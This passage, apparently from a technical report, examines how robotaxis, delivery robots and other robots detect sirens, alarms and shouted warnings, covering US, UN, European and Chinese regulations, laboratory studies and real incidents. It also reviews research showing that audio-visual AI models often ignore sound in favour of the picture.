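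These rules deal with robotaxis that have already stopped in the wrong place. They would have been useful at Guadalupe Street in Austin, where crews needed several minutes to get a row of Waymos moving. The time limits are too long to help with an approaching ambulance, which at 20 m/s covers 600 m in the 30 seconds that staff have to answer the phone and 2.4 km in the two minutes allowed for a closure.

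A much more general rule covers how the car should respond to the siren itself. A company must certify that its ADS is designed to detect and respond to road situations in compliance with the state's Vehicle Code, except where safety requires otherwise. Section 21806 of the code requires drivers to pull over to the right and stop when an emergency vehicle approaches with its siren sounding and a red light showing. California therefore requires the car to respond to vehicles with sirens, but does not require it to detect the sound. A company could comply without a microphone if its cars yielded to every emergency vehicle with a red light, provided that their cameras detected the light in time, which they would not do at a blind corner.

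To get a permit, a company must also describe its safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough. The company must normally have driven at least 50,000 test miles on public roads. At Waymo's rate of one encounter per 100 miles, that would include about 500 encounters with active emergency vehicles, most of them easy. Even if the car handled all 500 correctly, the true failure rate could be as high as about 0.6%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

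### How California enforces them

Since July 2026, a police officer in California who sees a driverless car break a traffic law can issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance". The company must pass the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if the officer considered the driving dangerous. The notice carries no fine. According to FindLaw's *California Code, Vehicle Code*, it does not create a presumption that the vehicle is unsafe, and the company can dispute what happened. Its main effect is to give the DMV a record of violations that does not depend on the company's account.

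IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026) reports that a later law, Senate Bill 1246, allows local penalties of up to $10,000 when an automated vehicle obstructs emergency crews for more than 30 minutes. The law also requires companies to provide stronger operator support from 2028. By Austin officials' timings, neither obstruction on the night of the shooting would have come close to the 30-minute limit. The penalty may encourage companies to keep recovery staff nearby, but it gives them no reason to shorten a five-minute obstruction to one minute.

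The DMV's power to demand information may be more useful. The DMV can ask a company about any safety incident, including one with an emergency crew, and the company must describe everything that contributed to it. The DMV could therefore ask whether a car detected a siren, which direction it detected the sound coming from, and how long it then took to react. Companies must also file quarterly summaries of incidents in which their driverless vehicles became immobilised, and companies that run fleets must include the times and places. These reports could begin to show how often robotaxis get stuck.

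Companies may not have to keep a recording of a siren that their car missed. They must store the ADS's sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before any collision and preserve it for three years, but the regulation doesn't specify whether this includes sound from a microphone that the ADS uses to detect sirens. The requirement also applies only to collisions, so a company need not keep a recording when its car blocks an ambulance. After a noncompliance notice, the DMV can ask for audio, but the rule refers to audio recorded from the start of the traffic stop, which may not include a siren that the car missed earlier.

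### The freeway ban

The DMV's most powerful tool is the permit. The DMV can use it to reduce a company's fleet, area or hours, or to require a person in each vehicle again, and can do so immediately if it finds an "imminent hazard". It used this power on 11 November 2026 to bar Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways.

Waymo was banned from California freeways mainly because of construction zones rather than emergency vehicles. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the DMV cited repeated incursions into closed lanes, which Waymo's earlier fixes had not prevented. On 5 November three Waymos entered a closure on Route 101, and the next day a Waymo tried to pass the highway patrol's traffic break on Interstate 280. Journalists have given two dates for the traffic break, and this account supports the earlier one. Sound is not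 known to have played a part in any of these incidents.

To have the ban lifted, Waymo must show that its cars can reliably detect and respond to emergency vehicles, construction zones and other hazards on freeways. The DMV has not published a pass mark or a deadline, so Waymo has to propose the evidence and the DMV has to judge it. This is much like the original permit process, except that Waymo now loses business until the DMV is satisfied.

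The ban had effects well beyond California. Waymo stopped using freeways throughout the US, which affected five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). The DMV had acted within a week of the two incidents it cited, whereas NHTSA's letter had produced no comparable, publicly visible change in four months.

### Texas

Texas long regulated driverless cars more lightly. Since 2017 it has required them to be capable of obeying traffic laws, but companies did not need a special state permit to run them. In 2025 the legislature passed Senate Bill 2807, which requires companies to get an authorisation for commercial driverless vehicles and lets the state suspend or restrict that authorisation. *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (EMS1, 2026) reports that the new rules require licensing, emergency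 response plans and stronger oversight, after robotaxis had blocked first responders.

An emergency response plan helps crews deal with the vehicle, but does not show that the vehicle will recognise them. In Texas, as in California, any requirement for a car to respond to sirens is in the traffic code. The Texas code is a little more demanding, because drivers must yield to a police vehicle lawfully using only its siren, as well as to an emergency vehicle using both sound and lights. A system that looks only for flashing lights cannot reliably obey that rule. It might recognise the police car by its paint, but it could not tell that the siren was on.

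Texas has a rule that in practice requires hearing, though whoever wrote it probably did not have automated vehicles in mind. Companies do not have to pass a test based on the rule before putting their cars on the road.

### The UN, Europe and China

On 24 June 2026 the UN body for vehicle rules adopted a regulation on automated driving and a matching global technical regulation. It adopted two because countries belong to different treaties. The EU countries, the UK and Japan use the first, under which an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale and the other members recognise the approval. The global regulation suits countries such as the US and China. By voting for it, the US committed itself to considering the rules for its own law, but not to adopting them unchanged.

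NHTSA's summary of the draft lists the driving task, the safety of people who use the automated driving system, the company's safety management, its testing, its safety case and monitoring after the vehicles enter service. Making way for an ambulance is part of the driving task, but the list does not mention emergency vehicles or sound separately. Under this system, a company shows compliance largely by defending its evidence, and the result will depend on how hard the authority questions that evidence.

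An older UN rule, Regulation 157, covers systems that keep a car in its lane while a driver stands ready to take over. It gives an approaching emergency vehicle as an example of when the system should hand control back, and normally allows the driver at least ten seconds to respond. An ambulance closing at 20 m/s covers 200 m in that time. A robotaxi can't use this approach because it has nobody to hand control to.

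| Jurisdiction | Emergency vehicles | Sound | Response | How a company shows compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN (2026) | Covered by the general driving task | Not among the listed topics | Safe driving in general | Safety case, audits, tests and monitoring |
| EU | Named among the things an ADS must detect | Not named in that list | "Appropriate" response within national traffic rules | Type approval, with tests and a review of documents |
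| Germany | Covered by the traffic code | Horn named together with blue light | Clear the way at once | Approval of the vehicle and of its operating area |
| UK | Covered by the duty to drive safely and legally | Highway Code tells drivers to listen | Let the vehicle pass while obeying signs | Authorisation under a 2024 Act |
| China | Covered by the traffic law | Siren named as a signal crews may use | Give way | National and local permits and tests |

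The EU's Regulation 2022/1426, on fully automated vehicles, is the most direct of these about detection, because it names emergency vehicles alongside other road users, roadworks and police officers. Each country's traffic law determines how the automated vehicle should manoeuvre in response.

German law most clearly makes sound relevant to driverless vehicles. A driverless vehicle must be able to follow the traffic rules by itself, and under section 38 of the traffic code, everyone else must immediately clear the way for a vehicle using a blue light and a horn together. A blue light alone is only a warning, for example at the scene of an accident. Two police cars can therefore look identical to a camera but require different responses. A car without microphones could yield to both, which would be safe in most places but would sometimes stop traffic unnecessarily.

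In the UK, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires an automated vehicle to travel "safely and legally", and ministers must aim for a level of safety at least equal to that of careful and competent human drivers. The Highway Code advises drivers to "look and listen" for emergency vehicles. That advice is not a technical requirement, but it would be hard to argue that a vehicle is as careful as a competent driver if it ignores a siren the driver would have heard. The government has planned to bring the full scheme into force in 2027, so nobody has tested that argument yet.

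China's road safety law allows police cars, fire engines and ambulances to use sirens and lights on urgent tasks, and requires other vehicles to give way. The duty comes from the emergency vehicle's task, so it applies however the other driver notices the vehicle.

### Should a rule require hearing?

All these systems set out what the vehicle must achieve and let companies choose the sensors. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* defends this approach, explaining that no single safety standard for automated driving exists and that the department did not intend to prescribe one. Companies must instead state which standards and methods they used. Jeff Farrah, who heads the Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association, welcomed the rules as a "clear, workable path", according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*.

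Emergency services have not publicly pressed for microphones either. They mostly demand ways to reach a person quickly, move the vehicle and keep other vehicles away. These priorities make sense for crews who have spent several minutes beside a stationary robotaxi, but they mean nobody with much influence is asking whether the car detected the sound of the crew's approach.

There are good reasons not to require a microphone specifically. A digital alert might one day work better, and a company could satisfy the rule with a cheap microphone whose signal the software makes little use of. The law does not generally require human drivers to hear either, since deaf people can hold an ordinary driving licence in the US and the UK. They can compensate by watching their mirrors, and an ADS with cameras on every side can watch in all directions at once.

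Unlike private motorists, American truck drivers who work between states must be able to hear a forced whisper from five feet away or pass an equivalent test, unless they obtain an exemption. A robotaxi company with thousands of cars is closer to a haulage firm than to a private motorist, which weakens the comparison between robotaxis and deaf motorists. But regulators have exempted many deaf truck drivers, so the trucking rule is a better argument for asking robotaxi companies for evidence of safe driving than for insisting that their cars can hear.

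Present rules such as "comply with the Vehicle Code" let a company choose its sensors but don't define the result they must achieve, so officials have no agreed way to check whether the choice was good enough. A test in which a building hides the ambulance until the last moment would give them one without requiring microphones. A car could pass by detecting the siren or receiving a digital message, but the test would also need to include ambulances without transmitters if any use public roads. A car that relied on cameras alone would fail unless it approached every blind corner very slowly.

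An NHTSA standard sets the minimum noise that quiet electric and hybrid cars must make at low speed so that pedestrians can hear them. It shows that the agency can write objective rules about sound, specifying levels, frequencies and microphone positions in a form that manufacturers can follow. However, measuring the sound a car emits is easier than measuring how well it recognises sounds.

Federal law may limit states' room to experiment. Once a federal standard covers an aspect of a vehicle's performance, a state cannot enforce a different standard for the same aspect. The technology-law blog Inside Global Tech argues that federal law may already override California's requirement for a two-way voice device, because the requirement concerns vehicle design. A state rule requiring microphones would face the same objection, but a rule about what the car does when an ambulance approaches looks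 more like traffic law, which states have always controlled.

Better records would help under either approach, and regulators could require them before setting a performance standard. A regulator could require a company to keep the siren detector's output, and a few seconds of outside sound, whenever an emergency crew reports an obstruction. An investigator could then establish whether the car had missed the siren or had detected it but responded wrongly. The clips would be short, and outside microphones raise fewer privacy concerns than the one in a Tesla's cabin.

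## How do robots respond to alarms, hazard sounds and shouted warnings?

Traffic codes require drivers to make way for sirens, but robots in homes, hospitals and warehouses have no equivalent rules for alarms. In the US, a smoke alarm gives three beeps and a pause, and a carbon monoxide alarm gives four. Both signals mean that people should get out, but neither indicates what a robot should do. A cleaning robot that heads for the exit may block the stairs, so it should probably stop beside a wall. A care robot might help more by checking whether anyone is still in bed, and a robot arm holding a pan of hot oil should put the pan down first. Designers therefore have to decide whether to make a robot stop, leave, investigate or call for help, depending on both the robot and the sound.

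Robots also have to hear over their own noise. In the open, a motor 25 cm from the microphone comes through about 30 dB louder than an equally loud person 8 m away. Motor noise changes with every movement, which makes it hard to filter out. But an indoor robot can usually stop its motors and listen for a second with little disruption, which a car in traffic often can't do.

### Investigating a thud or a fire alarm

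Someone who falls at home may make only one sound, a thud. In *HomeEmergency*, Mullen, Kumar and colleagues (2025) present software that sends a home robot to find the source of such a sound and decide whether anyone needs help. They tested it in 36 simulated homes with about seven rooms each. Half of the 1,152 trials began with the sound of a fall and half with a fire alarm. Half the trials in each group involved no emergency; for example, a suitcase had fallen over.

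The robot starts with a map of the home and a rough estimate of which rooms its owner uses at that hour. A sound recogniser labels what the microphone picks up, and a label such as "thud" starts a search. The software then gives each room a score:

score = (how likely the sound is in that room) × (how well the room fits the sound's direction)

For a fall, the first factor is the probability that the owner is in the room. For a fire alarm, it depends on the objects in the room that could start a fire, as rated by a language model. The second factor is 0.99 if the way to the room leads towards the sound and 0.01 if it doesn't.

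Suppose there is a 50% chance that the owner is in the office, a 30% chance of the kitchen and a 20% chance of the bedroom. The robot hears a thud ahead. The routes to the office and bedroom lead ahead, and the kitchen is behind. The scores are 0.495 for the office, 0.003 for the kitchen and 0.198 for the bedroom. Dividing each score by their sum gives probabilities of 71% for the office, 28% for the bedroom and less than 1% for the kitchen, so the robot tries the office first. If it finds nobody there, the owner is almost certainly in the bedroom.

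Along the way, an AI model checks the camera images for a fallen person, a fire or another danger. If it finds none, the robot keeps searching until it has covered the whole home.

The robot found the source of the sound in 75% of the fall trials and 86% of the fire trials. It missed 20% of the real falls and 31% of the real fires. The best competing method, which followed the direction of the sound, missed 53% of the falls and 47% of the fires. Most of the new system's failures came from poor routes or from reaching the limit of 500 small movements, and 21% came from collisions with walls or furniture. A real robot could keep searching after 500 movements, so it would find some of these emergencies late instead of missing them. A late response could still save someone who has fallen, but a fire may have spread by then.

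The robot did much better when the fall sound repeated, as it might if the person called for help. It then found the source in 90% of trials and missed only 7% of real falls. False reports were rare, at 3% of the trials in which only an object had fallen. A falling suitcase would therefore usually make the robot search the house, but would not lead to an ambulance call-out.

The simulator made the task easier by giving the robot the true direction of the doorway the sound came through. Without any direction, the robot missed 47% of real falls. Mullen and colleagues also ran 30 trials in four real apartments with a small robot that had to work out the direction from its own microphones. It found the source in 83% of trials. They report that it missed 10% of real falls, but this can't be exact, because there were only 15 such falls, so one miss would be 7% and two would be 13%. Neither the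 simulated homes nor the real ones had much background noise. Continual noise, such as building work next door, could make the robot search the house repeatedly.

In this design, a sound prompts the robot to search, but only the camera can confirm an emergency. That works for a fire or a person lying in the open, but a person who has fallen behind a bed may stay out of view, and carbon monoxide is invisible. The tests included no carbon monoxide alarm, but a robot that responded to one by searching the home with its camera would probably conclude that all was well. For that alarm, it would be better for the robot to wake the owner and call for help without looking for confirmation.

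### Keeping a greater distance

On a building site, a robot may do better to carry on with its work and leave more room around hazards. Mootz and Akhavian (2026), in *Control Barrier Functions with Audio Risk Awareness for Robot Safe Navigation*, simulated a wheeled robot that does this when it hears a jackhammer. It uses a control barrier function, a formula that is positive while the robot is at a safe distance and negative when it is too close. For a circular boundary around an obstacle, the formula is

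h = (x − x₀)² + (y − y₀)² − r²

where (x, y) is the robot's position, (x₀, y₀) is the centre of the obstacle and r is the radius of the area the robot must stay out of. If r is 1 m and the robot is 2 m from the centre, h is 4 − 1 = 3. On the boundary, h is zero.

The controller then limits how fast h may fall:

rate of change of h ≥ −c × h

With c set to 1 per second, h may fall by up to 3 per second when it is 3, by only 0.1 per second when it is 0.1, and not at all when it is 0. The robot can therefore approach quickly from far away but has to slow down or turn as it gets close. The study's version also includes the robot's speed in the formula, so that the controller can use both braking and steering. Software compares the robot's planned movement with this limit and changes the movement only as much as needed to stay within it.

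The jackhammer detector uses no machine learning. It checks whether the sound is at least 2 dB above the recent background and whether it repeats at regular intervals. When both are true, the software adds a safety margin to the radius around every obstacle, because it doesn't locate the jackhammer. With a microphone array, the robot could enlarge only the boundary around the jackhammer and leave itself more room elsewhere.

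Suddenly enlarging a boundary can leave the robot inside it. If the robot is 1.2 m from the centre when the radius r grows from 1 m to 1.5 m, the barrier function's value h falls from 0.44 to −0.81 although the robot hasn't moved. A control barrier function normally guarantees that a robot starting outside the boundary stays outside, but this doesn't cover a robot that is already inside. Mootz and Akhavian acknowledge this and judge their system by its results instead.

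They ran 15 trials of each version on a course with two obstacles, using recorded jackhammer sounds:

| Controller | Reached the target | Average closest distance to a boundary | Average time inside a boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| No obstacle avoidance | 15 of 15 | 17 cm inside | 1.57 s |
| Circular boundary | 5 of 15 | 13 cm outside | None |
| Elliptical boundary | 12 of 15 | 7.5 cm outside | None |

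The distances and times cover only the runs in which the robot reached its target. With a circular boundary, the robot often stopped in front of an obstacle and stayed there, because the controller kept it from moving forward and nothing steered it to one side. The elliptical boundary points towards the next target, so the robot can usually get past with a slight turn.

These results are stronger evidence for the elliptical boundary than for sound detection. The robot never drove the same course with the jackhammer detector switched off, so the trials can't show whether detecting the sound made it safer. Detection may even have made the robot more likely to get stuck, since larger boundaries leave narrower gaps. A stuck robot won't hit anything, but on a building site it might block the only way out.

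### Robots that could not hear before

Many general-purpose robots run on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Standard versions don't take in surrounding sound, so a robot using one would keep working through any alarm. Fan, Xu and colleagues added sound to one of these models, GR00T N1.7, in *Listen Before Act* (2026). Their version, ListenVLA, receives the last two seconds of audio along with the images. The audio part represents the kind of sound and how its loudness is changing.

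They tested it on eight simulated tasks, with 50 attempts at each. The robot always had to put something in a basket, but only sound could tell it which object to take or when to start. The three tasks in which it had to pick out a beep, music or barking are averaged here:

| Task | Without sound | ListenVLA |
|---|---|---|
| Find the one speaker that is playing | 22% | 64% |
| Find a named sound among three speakers | 39% | 92% |
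| Wait for an alarm clock to ring | 70% | 94% |
| Find and silence a buzzer | 28% | 44% |
| Shake boxes to find the one that rattles | 6% | 32% |
| Press buzzers to find the one that works, then silence it | 8% | 20% |

Across all eight tasks, success rose from 31% to 66%. With sound input but ordinary training, the model succeeded in 38% of attempts, so adding the sound accounted for only a small part of the gain. Many of its training demonstrations had nearly the same reaching movements, so it could learn those movements without learning when a sound should change them.

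Fan and colleagues therefore paired moments from different demonstrations in which the robot's position and view were almost the same, but the sound and the robot's next action differed. They trained the model to reproduce the difference in movement when only the sound changed. The same approach could suit warnings, since a robot needs to learn that an alarm changes what it should do even if everything looks normal. This would require recordings of robots responding correctly to alarms, so someone would first have to decide what the correct response is.

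The alarm-clock task most resembles a warning, but it is a weak test of hearing because the version without sound succeeded 70% of the time. A later trial with a real robot arm was stricter. The arm had to keep still until a box beeped, after a random delay of 3 to 12 seconds, and then start moving within 2 seconds. It did this in 13 of 15 attempts. In another test with a real arm, it picked the beeping box out of two in 11 of 15 attempts, but random choice would do at least that well about 6% of the time.

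Fan and colleagues have shown that robots can learn to act on sound, but none of their tasks involved danger. The alarm was the robot's cue to pick up a clock, which is convenient to test but almost the opposite of what most alarms mean. The researchers also did not test whether a robot would interrupt a task in response to an unexpected sound, which is what a warning requires.

### Recognising and locating a person who shouts

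A shouted warning is useful to a robot only if it can pick out the voice and work out who is speaking. Liu, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Sound Source Localization for Human-Robot Interaction in Outdoor Environments*, put 16 microphones on a stationary off-road vehicle. The operator has another microphone close to the mouth, as soldiers often do, and presses a button to send the vehicle a clean copy of the voice. The software uses this copy to find the moments and frequencies at which the voice is stronger than the noise, and estimates the speaker's direction mainly from those.

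In recordings mixed with other people's speech and white noise, direction estimates made with the clean copy had an average error of 4 degrees when the operator's voice was only 1 dB stronger than the interference. About 95% of them were within 5 degrees. Without the clean copy, the average error was 81 degrees and only 18% of estimates were within 5 degrees. In a separate outdoor test, many of the estimates made without it pointed roughly towards an air-conditioning vent.

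The system works well for a known operator but would be poor at picking up warnings from bystanders. A bystander has no microphone linked to the vehicle, so the software would treat a shout of "look out!" as noise and suppress it. The key calculation also took almost two seconds. A robot moving at walking pace, about 1.4 m/s, covers nearly 3 m in that time, which is too far for a "stop" command, though acceptable for "follow me". The vehicle's drive motors also weren't running during the tests.

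A robot could respond to a shout of "stop" before it knows where the speaker is. The speaker's direction matters more when the shout is "back up" or "not that way", or when the robot uses its cameras to check whether the speaker is facing it.

### Can a spoken "stop" replace the red button?

Industrial machines have an emergency stop, usually a red button on a yellow background. ISO 13850, the international standard for emergency stops, describes devices that people operate physically, such as buttons, pull-cords, bars and foot pedals. The device has to stay engaged until someone resets it, and resetting it must not restart the machine. The EU's Machinery Directive, which a new regulation replaces in January 2027, also requires the controls to be clearly visible and quick to reach.

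A voice command fits the rules for emergency stops badly. Software could keep a robot stopped after the speaker falls silent, but a newcomer can't see that the robot accepts a spoken "stop" or know which words it recognises. Reliability is a bigger obstacle, because a working speech recogniser may still miss a shout over the noise of a grinder, whereas a working button registers every press. ISO 13850 requires dangerous faults in the emergency stop to occur less than about three times in a million hours, but that limit covers equipment faults, so it can't be compared directly with the share of shouts a recogniser misses.

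A spoken "stop" can therefore supplement the stop button but shouldn't replace it. It would be most useful on mobile robots, because the button moves with the robot and may be 10 m from the person who needs it. A wireless stop button solves this problem more reliably for an operator, but it doesn't help a visitor who doesn't have one.

The spoken command also doesn't have to trigger an emergency stop, which cuts power to the motors either at once or after the machine has braked. A two-legged robot without power falls over, perhaps onto the person who shouted. A controlled stop, with the motors still holding the robot upright, would often be safer. It would also limit the harm from false or malicious shouts, because the robot could easily start again.

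### Delivery robots and emergency crews

Delivery robots provide most of the public evidence from outside the laboratory, because they work on streets where people film them. In June 2026, ClickOnDetroit's *DoorDash robot rolls up on SWAT standoff* reported that a robot called Dot had entered a police operation in Chandler, Arizona, and did not leave when ordered to. Police had to call DoorDash, the delivery company that built it, and a technician took it away in a truck. Moritz's *DoorDash Food Delivery Robot Refuses to Leave SWAT Scene* reported that officers had ordered the robot out repeatedly and that it was still there when they set off a stun grenade.

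DoorDash replied that the robot had "behaved as designed" by stopping and waiting safely. *Food Delivery Robot Caught in the Middle of Arizona SWAT Situation* describes video in which it kept moving towards the police perimeter, so it may have stopped only later. Waiting is also a poor response to an order to leave. DoorDash's *Meet Dot* states that the company has tested the robot around emergency vehicles, but this doesn't establish whether it can hear them or understand speech. If it can't, the robot may have behaved as designed and still have had a functional insufficiency, as ISO 21448 defines it.

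In 1st Responder News' *Automated Delivery Robot disrupts Jersey City Fireground Activity*, Battalion Chief Richard Gorman describes a similar incident in Jersey City. A robot made by Avride went under tape that the crew had strung at chest height. Firefighters who were lowering a 35-foot (11 m) ladder near power lines stopped work, then moved the ladder and a hose out of the way while the robot turned back and forth looking for a route. Avride's local manager told the department that the robot would have recognised a traffic cone. Gorman doesn't mention anyone shouting at the robot, and he advises other crews to use a stop gesture.

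Gorman also warns that these robots may not give way when crossing a street, because a fire engine enters their field of view only when it has reached the crossing. Hearing the siren would help. Avride gives the robot's speed as 5 to 8 km/h, at which it needs 4.5 to 7 seconds to cross a street 10 m wide. An engine approaching at 20 m/s covers 90 to 140 m in that time. A robot that heard the siren while still on the pavement could stay there. This is a much easier decision than a car has to make, because the robot wouldn't need to know the siren's direction or distance.

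Avride's robotaxi has microphones for analysing the sounds around it, according to the company's *First Responder Interaction Plan*. Avride also advertises its delivery robot's "unique audio notifications", but those are sounds the robot makes. A company that already has siren detection software for its cars could presumably adapt it for a pavement robot at modest cost.

In Los Angeles, a Serve delivery robot stopped in the middle of a road in front of a fire engine that had its lights and siren on. The engine had to halt for about five seconds, according to The Autopian's *Emergency Vehicles Should Be Equipped To Just Run Over Delivery Robots*. At 15 m/s it would have covered 75 m in that time, and it lost more time braking and accelerating. The robot may not have detected the siren, or it may have detected it but had no good plan for leaving the road. *Safety at Serve, from Principle to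 Practice* (Streeter, 2026) lists lidar, cameras, satellite positioning and motion sensors among the robot's equipment, but no microphone. The list is incomplete, so this is only weak evidence that the robot can't detect sound.

Serve has staff on duty at all hours who can pause, reroute or disable a robot, Diaz explains in *Introducing Our First Responder Interaction Plan (FRIP)*. They could help at a scene like the one in Jersey City, but they probably could not have understood the situation in Los Angeles and moved the robot in five seconds.

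Other reports contain even less about sound. An ambulance carrying a patient collided with a delivery robot in Hollywood in January 2026, and the crew had to transfer the patient to another ambulance. Nicol (2026), in *LAFD Ambulance, Delivery Robot Collide in Hollywood*, doesn't mention whether the siren was on. Landymore, in *Two Delivery Bots Blunder Into the Middle of a Police Incident*, describes what looks like a route-planning problem, in which two robots met face to face beside police and firefighters and couldn't decide which should go first.

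No public account of these cases shows that a robot detected a siren or a spoken order, or even that it had a working microphone. Alarms are common in hospitals, warehouses and building sites, but evidence from these places is even harder to find, because few bystanders film there and employers have little reason to publish a video of a robot blocking a fire exit.

### Trains and aircraft

A train demolished a delivery robot operated by Coco in Miami on 15 January 2026. A witness told the news agency Storyful that the robot had been stuck on the tracks for about 15 minutes, as FOX 7 Austin's *Caught on camera* (2026) reports. Coco blamed a rare hardware failure, according to NDTV's *Food Delivery Robot Stuck On Tracks Demolished By Train In Miami*. Hearing the train's horn wouldn't have helped the robot, because it couldn't move. But if the robot or Coco's staff had recognised that it was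 on a track, there would probably have been time to warn the railway.

Patronis (2026), a member of Congress, asked the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US transport accidents, whether it was looking into the collision. He also asked whether its advice for level crossings should differ for automated vehicles with no people on board. Nobody was hurt in Miami, but even a light robot with nobody on board can endanger a train's passengers if it damages or derails the train.

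The case for microphones is stronger for drones, because some light aircraft don't broadcast their position and are hard for a small camera to spot. The American company Zipline has fitted microphones to its delivery drones to detect and avoid other aircraft. Its descriptions of the design don't show how often the microphones miss an aircraft in service, or mistake a lorry or a lawnmower for a plane.

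At these distances the speed of sound matters much more than on the road. Sound from a plane 2 km away takes 5.8 seconds to reach the drone, and a plane flying at 60 m/s moves 350 m in that time. If the plane is crossing the drone's path, it will be about 10 degrees away from where the sound seems to come from. The drone's software can correct for this after tracking the sound for a while, but it has to pick out the sound over the noise of propellers that may be only centimetres from the microphones.

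## Do AI models that both see and hear take notice of sound?

An AI model with a microphone may not use it. When Fan and colleagues added sound to a robot's vision-based model, most of the benefit came only after they changed the training. Audio-visual language models, which take sound, video and text as input, also often follow the picture when the sound supports a different conclusion. This tendency, called visual dominance, matters at a blind junction, where the microphones can pick up a siren while the cameras show an empty street.

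### How a model combines sound and video

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers called a vector. A vision encoder cuts video frames into patches and produces a vector for each. An audio encoder does the same with the spectrogram. Small networks called adapters then convert these vectors into the form the language model uses for text. The result is a single sequence of video, sound and text, often with each stretch of sound placed beside the frames from the same moment.

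The sequence then passes through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention lets every position draw information from earlier positions, weighting some more than others. Suppose that when the model is about to write a word, one layer gives a weight of 0.3 to the video, 0.01 to the sound and the rest to text. The sound then has almost no direct influence at that layer, but it may still have an indirect influence if the text positions drew information from it in earlier layers.

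A model that both sees and hears is attractive for driving because it can relate a siren, a road sign and a spoken order without an engineer writing a rule for each combination. *Looking and Listening Inside and Outside* adds that a phrase such as "sirens approaching from behind" is already in the form that language models reason in. A robot could instead pass a speech recogniser's transcript to an ordinary language model, but the transcript would leave out tone of voice and every sound that isn't speech, according to *Towards the Vision-Sound-Language-Action Paradigm* (2026). A screamed "stop" would look the same as a calm one, and a smoke alarm would not appear.

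Tesla is moving towards models that both see and hear. Kurek, in *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, describes large models that control the company's cars and legged robots directly from sensors "such as vision, audio". *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, a set of notes on a 2025 talk by the Tesla executive Ashok Elluswamy, lists audio at 48,000 samples a second among the inputs to the driving network. By the figures in the notes, seven cameras supply about 1.5 billion image patches in 30 seconds, while one microphone supplies 1.4 million samples, a ratio of about a thousand to one. This doesn't prove that the network neglects sound, but it has to detect a siren in input that is almost entirely visual.

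At least one released version of Tesla's driver-assistance software does not yet use audio inputs for emergency vehicles. Release notes from May 2026 for Australia and New Zealand, reproduced in Tessie's *Version 2026.8.3.10* (2026), still list them under "Upcoming Improvements".

### The siren outside the picture

*Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?* (Selvakumar, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of visual dominance. It illustrates the problem with a street scene in which a blue car and a woman walking a dog are visible but silent, and the only sound is the siren of an ambulance out of view. When asked what it sees and hears, the model describes a car engine and a barking dog but leaves out the siren.

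To measure the effect, the researchers took 500 clips from AudioCaps, a collection of YouTube videos with human descriptions of the sounds. Half the clips kept their own soundtracks. For the other half, software picked soundtracks from different videos that were as unlike the picture as possible. The main tests used Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, a small open model. A second language model scored how faithfully each of Qwen's descriptions matched the sounds, and these scores agreed well with those of human raters. The average score was 60% on the matched clips and 23% on the mismatched ones.

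Information about the sound did reach the middle of the network. The researchers took the vectors at the audio positions there and applied the model's own final step, which turns vectors into words. This produced words such as "drill", "horse" and "keyboard", some of them in Chinese. By this measure, 61.4% of the sound content was still present inside the model on the mismatched clips. Two other open models showed the same pattern. MiniCPM-o 2.6 had 75.4% of the sound content inside the model and 22.1% in the description, while VideoLLaMA 2.1 had 59.9% and 34.1%.

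These comparisons exaggerate the gap somewhat, because the internal score counts only how many of the real sounds were found inside the model, whereas the score for a description also falls when the model invents sounds. But Selvakumar and colleagues also found real sounds inside the model that the description had left out, and the difference in scoring can't explain that.

They then tested where the sound gets lost by blocking the words being generated from drawing on either the video or the audio positions, nine neighbouring layers at a time. They asked the model only what it heard. On mismatched clips, blocking the video in the last layers improved the answers by about half, nearly to the level for matched clips, because the picture had been interfering with the sound. On matched clips, blocking the audio made the answers only about 10% worse, because the model could guess most sounds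 from the picture. Blocking the audio never made the model worse at describing what it saw.

The attention weights fit this account. Sound received 40 to 50% of the attention in the first few layers and almost none in the later ones, where video received 20 to 40%. However, blocking the video helped less in MiniCPM-o.

The researchers suspect that the bias comes from training dominated by images. They gave the video and the words written so far to a related model that can't process audio, and 85% of the sound-related tokens were among its top three guesses for the next token. In one clip, a helicopter flew over a city while the soundtrack contained only a crying baby and a child talking. The audio-visual model described the helicopter's sound as "clear and distinct", as the model without audio would have predicted. The 85% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because the earlier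 words can make the next one easy to guess without audio, as when "crying" follows "a baby".

### Hearing things that are silent

Relying too heavily on vision can make a model report sounds that aren't there, as well as miss real ones. In *When Eyes and Ears Disagree*, Ye, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested this with AV-ConfuseBench. They muted one instrument in videos of several musicians playing together and asked models whether it could be heard. Although the question mentioned that some sound was missing, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B answered correctly 9.6% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash 28.8% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 68.5%.

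The test has only 73 questions from 39 videos, and the right answer is always "no". A model that said "no" to everything would score 100%, so the test measures how readily a model says "yes" to something it can see. A similar error on the road would be to report that a parked ambulance's siren is wailing when only its lights are on. A car that yielded to the ambulance would lose little, but an investigator who relied on the model's account would wrongly conclude that the siren was on.

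Ye and colleagues also developed a training method to address this problem. A separate audio-only model describes what is relevant in the soundtrack. The audio-visual model is rewarded when its own description of the sound agrees with that one and its answer is right. A further stage of training reduces its uncertainty about the final answer. The researchers report gains of 10 to 30%, but on other tests. For example, accuracy on questions about musical performances rose from 55.0% to 79.5%. On the muted instruments, training raised the number of right answers from 6 to 20 out of 73, which is still far worse than tossing a coin.

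### Does the model notice the conflict?

In *Compositional Failure in Audio-Visual LLMs*, Sudheer, Li and colleagues (2026) tested models on clips whose sound and picture didn't match, such as a dog with the sound of a car. InternVideo2 scored 60.1% on AVHBench, a public set of questions about sound and picture, but only 27.8% on the mismatched clips. The researchers argue that the mismatch misled the model, since guessing on yes/no questions would have scored about 50%.

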